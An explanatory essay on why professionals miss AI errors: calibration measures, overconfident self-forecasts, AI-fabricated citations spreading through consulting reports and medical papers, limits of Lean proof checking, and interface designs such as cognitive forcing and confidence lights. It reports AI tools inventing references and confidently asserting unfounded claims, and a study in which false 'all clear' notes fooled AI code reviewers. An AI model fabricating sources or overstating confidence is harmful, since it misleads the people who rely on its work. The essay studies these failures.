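Without outside evidence, the accountant could judge only the reply itself, and fluent prose is no guide to accuracy. Sánchez used Anthropic's Fable 5 as an assistant while preparing his paper. In several replies, it gave accurate tables of his results alongside three unfounded claims about the paper, including that the paper lacked a test of long chains of look-ups. He saw no obvious difference in tone between the accurate and unfounded material, and found the errors by going back to the documents. This single incident can't show how often such errors happen.

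A real citation can also fail to support the claim it is attached to. The accountant's treaty article existed, so checking that it was real would not have exposed the problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it supports that claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case.

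She could also have asked the chatbot how sure it was. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that people naturally adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. This makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence.

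The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ the number in band *m*, accₘ the share of that band's answers that are right, and confₘ their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them and gets 54 (90%) right. It states 80% confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

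Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), two versions of Meta's Llama were both about 95% accurate but had expected calibration errors of 0.123 and 0.039.

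Averaged across the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread may be noise, since each specialty had only 100 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps between confidence and accuracy in samples that small. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model can have the same score as an overconfident one. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't show that at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does.

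ECE also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence can help a professional tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's average confidence in its readings of heart tracings was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's figures were 75.1% and 72.7%. A doctor could not have used either difference to decide which tracings to read again. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat better on the balneology exam, where it was more likely to be right when it reported higher confidence.

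Software that estimates a model's confidence has not solved the problem. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained a range of these estimators on the step-by-step reasoning of six open models, then tested them on questions in law, medicine, finance and other fields. The best estimator scored a right answer above a wrong one in about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

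A single model's calibration varies greatly from one task to another. In Sánchez's test, when GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it reported at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Fable 5 was close to perfectly calibrated on Sánchez's questions when it had only the relevant documents, but a little overconfident when it had the whole folder. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated in one department will be well calibrated in another.

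How overconfident a model is depends partly on how hard the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, although their true chance of being right was 9.6%. One likely reason for the pattern is that confidence responds only loosely to difficulty, so it falls too little as accuracy drops. If professionals mostly consult a tool on questions they find hard, and those questions are also hard for the tool, its confidence will be most inflated on the questions where they rely on it most.

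Newer models seem to be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.069 for the later and larger Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 0.053 of the one human who took the test. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found better calibration when the prompt included a definition of each confidence level and an instruction to look for reasons the answer might be wrong.

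Models are much worse at forecasting whether they can do a difficult job, which is what someone needs to know before delegating it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After exclusions, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Solving nine open problems in under three weeks is impressive, but anyone who had relied on the forecasts would have expected far more.

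The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. When a problem the model solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The design somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence, because the list included only problems on which the model was optimistic, and such a list will contain many of its worst overestimates. The BCG consultants misjudged what GPT-4 could solve, and these results suggest that asking the model would not have fixed this.

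### Long documents and short track records

Even a correct figure for the accuracy of single answers can mislead people about a whole document. Suppose each claim in a memo has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent. A memo with 40 claims would then have a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of having no errors, and the average memo would contain two errors. Each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right for the memo to have a 90% chance of being error-free.

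Errors in real documents often aren't independent, because one misread fact can invalidate every claim that depends on it. If one memo in ten had half its claims wrong and the other nine had no errors, 95% of claims would still be right, but 90% of memos would be error-free. A firm therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are, so that it can tell whether to expect an error in most memos, as it should if errors are independent, or to look for the few memos that are badly wrong.

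An AI may also have a small error rate even if a reviewer has checked many of its outputs and found no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 300 outputs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who checks 300 outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after finding no errors is approximately 3/*n*.

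If those 300 outputs were single claims, a true error rate of 1% would still leave at least one error in about a third of 40-claim memos. Smaller samples leave even more uncertainty. Sánchez confirmed all 25 of the answers in his sample that had passed both his grader and an automated second check, but he notes that this result is consistent with a false-pass rate of up to roughly 13%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If she catches only 60% of them, the upper limit after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.7%. A professional who thoroughly checks five outputs a week needs more than a year to reach 300, and by then the model has probably changed. Firms can pool their checks, including audits of finished work, but only if the cases are similar enough to belong in one sample.

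### Why users' impressions are weak evidence

Few professionals keep such records, and most judge a tool by how well it seems to have worked so far. The best-known evidence against trusting such impressions is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, as summarised on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

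The slowdown has probably ended. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who returned from the first study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that these estimates probably understate the speedup.

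The estimates are probably low because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This makes a tool's effect harder to measure, because the unaided work needed for comparison is disappearing.

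The developers may well be right today that AI makes them faster, but their impressions are weak evidence because they were just as sure when it was slowing them down. METR still warns that reports of very large gains can be unreliable. Still, the developers had some idea of where the tool would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

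METR's trials measured time, not correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about errors. But delays are easier to notice than errors, so professionals' impressions of a tool's accuracy are probably even less reliable than the developers' impressions of its speed.

### What a mechanical check can settle

In some fields, a machine can check part of the work within seconds. Programmers run tests, which execute the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests catch many errors that a reader would miss, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. A billing script can pass every test and still mishandle refunds if no test includes a refund. If an AI writes both the script and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

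Mathematics has a stricter check, the programming language Lean. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software verifies that every step follows from the ones before. A recent release of AI-written mathematics shows how much this helps. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

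Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and that the three OpenAI withdrew did not. This is expected if Lean catches such mistakes, since a proof with a wrong sign in a crucial step would not pass. But three withdrawals within a day are weak evidence about the error rate in the almost 400 other manuscripts without code.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one the author meant. Xena, a blog about using Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a number type that includes zero. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

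Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon notice that slip. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, and Khaitan and colleagues found two among their 100 problems. In one, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, in which case an equation in the problem imposed no real condition. In the other, they had left out a technical condition from the original. ChatGPT answered both questions correctly as written, but its answers did not solve the problems that mathematicians had posed, so the researchers excluded them.

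Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 manuscripts with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

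Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, and takes far less work than checking a whole proof. It gets harder when Lean's standard library lacks the definitions needed. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. Because of similar gaps in the library, some proofs in the study by Khaitan and colleagues assume certain geometric facts. The checking software can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that has since been patched.

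AI can help check whether a Lean statement matches the original problem. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each statement back into plain English and another compare the translation with the problem. This exposed two mistakes in an earlier draft, including a missing link between two coordinate systems that would have left one condition empty.

Tax law has no equivalent of Lean, but a program could apply the treaty's rules to a given type of income and calculate the tax without error. The accountant would first have to enter the type of income. If she chose the one in the chatbot's article, the program would apply the rules correctly, but the resulting tax would be wrong.

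## How does one unchecked error spread into other people's work?

An error in a document spreads when people reuse the document because they trust whoever signed it. Suppose a colleague takes over the client with the foreign flat next year. He looks up how the accountant treated the rent in the client's last return and does the same. The firm then adds the case to its guidance on foreign property, and a trainee quotes that guidance to another client. The chatbot's answer is now the firm's policy, although nobody has checked it against the treaty and the trainee doesn't know it came from a chatbot.

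### From a draft to a source

A KPMG report spread in much the same way, but in public. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm published a study of how companies use AI agents to serve customers. Some of its national firms issued local versions that were mostly identical apart from the foreword and contact details, so more people put their names to the same claims. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper then covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it in their answers.

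KPMG withdrew its AI report in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, writes that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the report described their use of AI incorrectly.

GPTZero, which sells software for checking citations, judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had altered or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The report cites a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents to predict disruptions, but the release doesn't mention AI. GPTZero infers from the pattern of mistakes that an AI research tool produced them. The company profits from finding such errors, but the four organisations' complaints don't depend on its inference.

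News stories also repeated the report's claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71% for a similar statement. The 55% may have an innocent explanation, but journalists had little reason to question a figure published under KPMG's name. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that GPTZero's chief executive calls such repeats "secondary hallucinations".

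In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on how it enforces welfare rules. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media. A corrected version, published in October, disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned, BusinessNow.mt reports. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

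A judge's signature can give readers even more reason to trust an invented source. In the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia signed an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared. The order relied on two court decisions that did not exist. It stood until the wife appealed, when the Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out and fined the lawyer $2,500.

### Why later readers check less

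Nobody can recheck everything they read, so it is usually sensible to assume that whoever signed a document checked it. That assumption fails when the signer relied on somebody else. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers. Of these, 91.5% said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, and 3.2% said that reviewers do. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly. But 41.5% of respondents admitted that, as authors, they paste in ready-made references without checking them. The sample is small, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so researchers may check less than these figures suggest.

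People were copying references without checking them long before chatbots existed. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper. They found misprints in 196 of them, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way, so most of the repeats must have been copied. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have consulted the original or another reliable record. Some of the rest may have read the paper and copied the reference for convenience, though the two researchers argue that this is rare.

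Writers who copy from earlier papers can repeat errors in a source's content as well as in its page numbers. *Theory of citing* (2011), a follow-up to the misprint study, describes seven papers that quoted a passage by the writer Ortega and also cited an earlier work that had misquoted it. Six of the seven repeated every distortion. Another study in the same review found a much lower rate, with 23% of citing papers sharing an error in a well-known book.

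A famous publisher is only a weak sign that someone checked the references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared biomedical journals by scientific impact. The top tenth had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth markedly more, but the journals in between showed no clear trend.

### Invented references in medical papers

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, nearly published a reference to a source that did not exist. He had used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting, and the tool inserted the reference. The journal queried it before publication, according to Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*.

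Topaz and his colleagues then audited about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that each of the 97.1 million references they checked carried an identifier that should lead to a record in PubMed, an index of medical research. Their software compared each reference with that record, ignored formatting differences and searched four databases for the titles that still didn't match. If a title appeared in none of them, the software classed the reference as fabricated.

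Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an analysis that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one paper in 458. Among papers from early 2026 (up to the seventh week), it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. The twelvefold rise in many headlines appears to refer to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

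Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, which leaves about 45 that they had corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and publishers probably didn't know about most of the fabrications, so the figure is better evidence that they fail to detect fabrications than that they are unwilling to act.

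The audit can't show how many of the references came from AI. Topaz and his colleagues name other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts). Changes in which journals the archive indexes could also have contributed. The data start in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, so the audit has no earlier period for comparison.

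Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in four collections of papers and found that the share with no matching publication stayed fairly level until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The share was higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. These are correlations, but they make AI the most likely main cause of the rise.

Zhao and colleagues found that preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a journal, show a jump similar to the one in journal papers in mid-2024. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation for the timing, given by Topaz's group, that journals take months to publish a paper. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI tools that search the web and compile references by themselves.

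Both groups found a sharp rise in invented references, but their estimates differ so much that the true number is not yet known to within a factor of ten. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is equivalent to about 14 invented references per 100 papers, while Topaz's figure for the end of that year is about 0.5 per 100. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz's group left out references without a PubMed identifier. This explains part of the gap, since an invented paper seems less likely than a real one to have an identifier. The group also estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues inferred their total from the rise in unmatched references and did not confirm each one.

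Topaz fears that fabricated studies will affect patients' care, because doctors follow guidelines, guidelines rely on systematic reviews, and reviews rely on individual studies. In one paper his team examined, 18 of 30 references were fake, and some of those have since appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews. This shows that the references are spreading, but not that they have changed anyone's treatment. A reviewer who needed a study's results for a calculation would look for the study and find that it didn't exist. The greater risk is probably in background claims, such as a statement that a technique is safe, because a reviewer may copy the reference without looking for the data.

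### When do checks stop an error?

As a simple model, suppose *k* people reuse each document that contains an error, and each of them catches it with probability *c*. On average, *k*(1 − *c*) new documents will contain the error. If this number is greater than 1, each round of reuse produces more wrong documents than the one before. With three reuses per document, people must catch the error more than two-thirds of the time for it to die out. With ten, they must catch it more than 90% of the time.

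The table shows what happens to one error when three people reuse each document.

| Chance that each person catches the error | New copies per existing copy | New copies in the fifth round | Total after five rounds, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.55 | 108 | 177 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 21 |
| Two-thirds | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

Real catch rates can be close to the top row. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors, editors and reviewers therefore removed about 15%. On arXiv, a preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators. The moderators don't systematically check references, but caught some because the manuscripts they rejected for other reasons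 contained more invented ones. These are all checks before publication, and people who later reuse a paper may catch more or fewer errors.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The sample includes only citations that reviewers missed, so it can't show what share of invented citations they catch.

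The misprint study gives rough estimates of both *k* and *c*. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, each new citer takes the reference from one earlier paper, so *k* averages about 1. For *c*, we can use their estimate of the share of citers who consult a reliable record, which is 22% for this paper. Each copy then leads to 0.78 new copies, so a misprint should appear about 4.5 times on average before dying out. The actual average was 4.4, but a close match is expected because they estimated the 22% from the same data. Even when each copy leads to fewer than one new copy on average, a few errors can still spread widely, as did one misprint that appeared 78 times.

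The model treats the catch rate, *c*, as constant, but an error may become harder to catch as it spreads. Xu and colleagues argue that each new citation makes an invented source look more credible. Suppose each document is reused three times, and people catch 70% of errors in the first round and 50% in the second. Then 100 errors become 90 after the first round and 135 after the second, so errors that seemed to be dying out start to increase.

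An error can also keep spreading after someone catches it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44.4% of respondents said that when they find a suspicious reference, they check it privately or ignore it. Someone who does this keeps the error out of her own paper but leaves it in the original for the next reader. Rudge did much more to stop the errors in Deloitte's report by making them public.

### The cost of catching other people's errors

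People may stay quiet partly because checking takes so long. Xu and colleagues used software to flag 2,530 suspicious citations in conference papers, and 16 people then spent about a month checking them by hand. If they worked full time, each citation took about an hour to check, though making up or miscopying it had presumably taken seconds. They found around 740 invalid citations, so roughly seven in ten flags were false alarms.

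Something similar happens between colleagues. In 2025 BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it. Forty per cent said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. These figures rely on memory, and some employees may have blamed AI for work that a colleague did badly unaided. But they suggest that recipients spend part of the time that AI saves the writer. A recipient who doesn't have time to repair the work may pass it on uncorrected.

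### Formulas that nobody reopens

Spreadsheets spread errors in much the same way, usually without AI. Someone who copies a faulty formula down a column reuses it hundreds of times and checks almost none of the copies, so *k* is very large and *c* is close to zero. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Faulty formulas, typing errors and mistakes in moving data caused 71 of them. Earlier research cited in the paper found errors in roughly 1% to 5% of formula cells.

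The best-known case is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economic growth falls sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Governments widely cited the result to justify austerity. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula for an average had left out five countries. Critics also disputed the paper's methods. Even a careful reader of the published paper could not have seen that countries were missing from the formula, because the error was visible only in the spreadsheet.

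Recipients catch some errors when they know what the result should look like. In 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education money because a row had shifted in an Excel file. The county was expecting $25 million, so it noticed the error and returned the extra. In Gallatin County, taxpayers overpaid $8.5 million because of an unnoticed spreadsheet error. They presumably had no independent figure to compare with their bills.

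Thorne and Collins could study only failures that became public, so their collection can't show what share of errors people catch. They think most spreadsheet errors probably get corrected before they matter.

### The same mistake from several directions

The model also assumes that people catch or miss an error independently of each other, which is doubtful if they all use the same tool. Suppose 1,000 accountants each have a client who has inherited a flat abroad. If they work separately and each has a 2% chance of misreading the relevant tax treaty, about 20 will get it wrong, in various ways. If they all ask one chatbot, which gives everyone the same answer and has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do.

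The expected number of wrong returns is 20 either way, but the shared mistake is harder to notice. An accountant who compares her answer with a colleague's will find that they agree, and a tax inspector may take the error for standard practice. Once someone finds the mistake, though, a single correction can reach everyone. Chatbots' answers vary with the wording of the question, so actual cases fall somewhere between these extremes.

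In the nearest documented example, Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for one AI paper in 16 conference papers. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts such papers, produces that wrong title and may be the source. Authors may also have copied the error from each other. No one seems to have measured how often professionals receive the same wrong answer from one language model.

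Errors can also get into the databases people use to check references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a nonexistent paper that has an entry in a scholarly database, so an author could cite it in good faith without using AI. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar. Their software counted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title, so it would have accepted an invented reference that enough people had copied.

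ChatGPT and Gemini both drew on KPMG's report, so a user who checked its claims with both chatbots could have mistaken one unreliable source for two that agreed.

Shared blind spots also make a second review less useful. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors. If a second reviewer is equally good and misses errors independently of the first, 16 will remain. But if both reviewers are the same AI model, and that model cannot recognise 30 of the 40 errors it missed, at least 30 will remain.

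A false assurance from another tool may also cause an AI reviewer to miss an error. Liu and Gao tested this with models that look for security flaws in code. They gave the models pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with it repaired, along with notes from a separate code-analysis program, some of them deliberately false. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models detected was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely stated that a check was missing from repaired code, accuracy never fell significantly and often rose, because the models looked for the check and found it.

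Liu and Gao found the difference again when they repeated the test on seven more models. This suggests that an AI reviewer is more likely to miss another tool's false "all clear" than its false alarms. The tests covered only single functions in the programming languages C and C++, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other work.

Telling the models to be sceptical of the notes did not reliably help. Having the model compare each note with the code in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The models could make this comparison because they had the code. To check a note approving the treaty article in the accountant's return, an AI would need the treaty and the details of the client's rent as well as the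 return.

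## Which changes to the tool or the task help people catch errors?

In some experiments, people catch more of an AI's errors when they have to think before seeing its answer, or when a warning marks the answers most likely to be wrong. Neither change works everywhere, and both can lead people to reject correct answers. Explanations have helped less often, except where they make an answer easy to check.

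### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they accept advice. Medicine and aviation used versions of them, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. For each pictured meal, their 199 online participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

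Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
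| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing clearly helped, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals.

Forcing also seems to have made people less accurate on the meals the AI got right. It added 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong but only one point overall, so people must have done about 5 points worse on the others, presumably because they turned down good advice. At those rates, forcing would lower total accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, and many professional tools are wrong less often than that. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

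The closest test with doctors and a language model found no benefit from answering before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85% on average, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group's first answers had scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

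This conflicts with the meal experiment less than it seems to. Nobody planted errors in GPT-4's analysis, which on its own scored as well as either group of doctors. Answering first could therefore prevent little over-reliance, and it gave the doctors an opinion to defend.

The second opinion was also less independent than Everett and colleagues intended, because doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that its analysis drew on them anyway. A doctor who answers first should therefore record her answer where the tool can't see it. One version of the instructions reproduced in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* does this by having the AI finish its own analysis before inviting the doctor to paste in hers. An analysis written without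 knowledge of the user's view, like the unbiased examples in the number game, has a fair chance of contradicting it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan by GPT-4o and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan, and another considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

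The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. The difference between those two was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise, and doing both exercises brought no significant gain. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had much lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no exercise, even though its raw accuracy was higher. The same analysis reverses which tasks people found harder, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the assumptions exercise did improve accuracy compared with no exercise.

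Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such exercises might help. Seven did not look at the source material, such as a set of product reviews, until the AI had produced its draft. The exercises often led people to go back to the source material.

Forcing has also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. Forcing may fail in such cases because making people think doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to reach a better answer. The participants in the meal experiment could recognise the right ingredient about half the time without help.

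### Warning lights

The most encouraging result with professionals comes from a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The set-up was much the same as in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, but both groups received GPT-5.1 recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

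According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The table uses invented ratings and assumes a test accuracy of 80%.

| Recommendation | The three ratings | Average | Light |
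|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and one model is fooled | 95%, 55%, 45% | 65% | Red |
| Wrong, and two models are fooled | 98%, 97%, 50% | 82% | Orange |
| Wrong, and all three are fooled | 98%, 97%, 96% | 97% | Orange |
| Right | 98%, 97%, 96% | 97% | Orange |

If all three models share an error, the wrong recommendation gets the same light as a correct one. Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement, as in the second row, where two high ratings outweigh a low one from the model that detected a problem. Basing the colour on the lowest rating would preserve that warning but also produce more false alarms.

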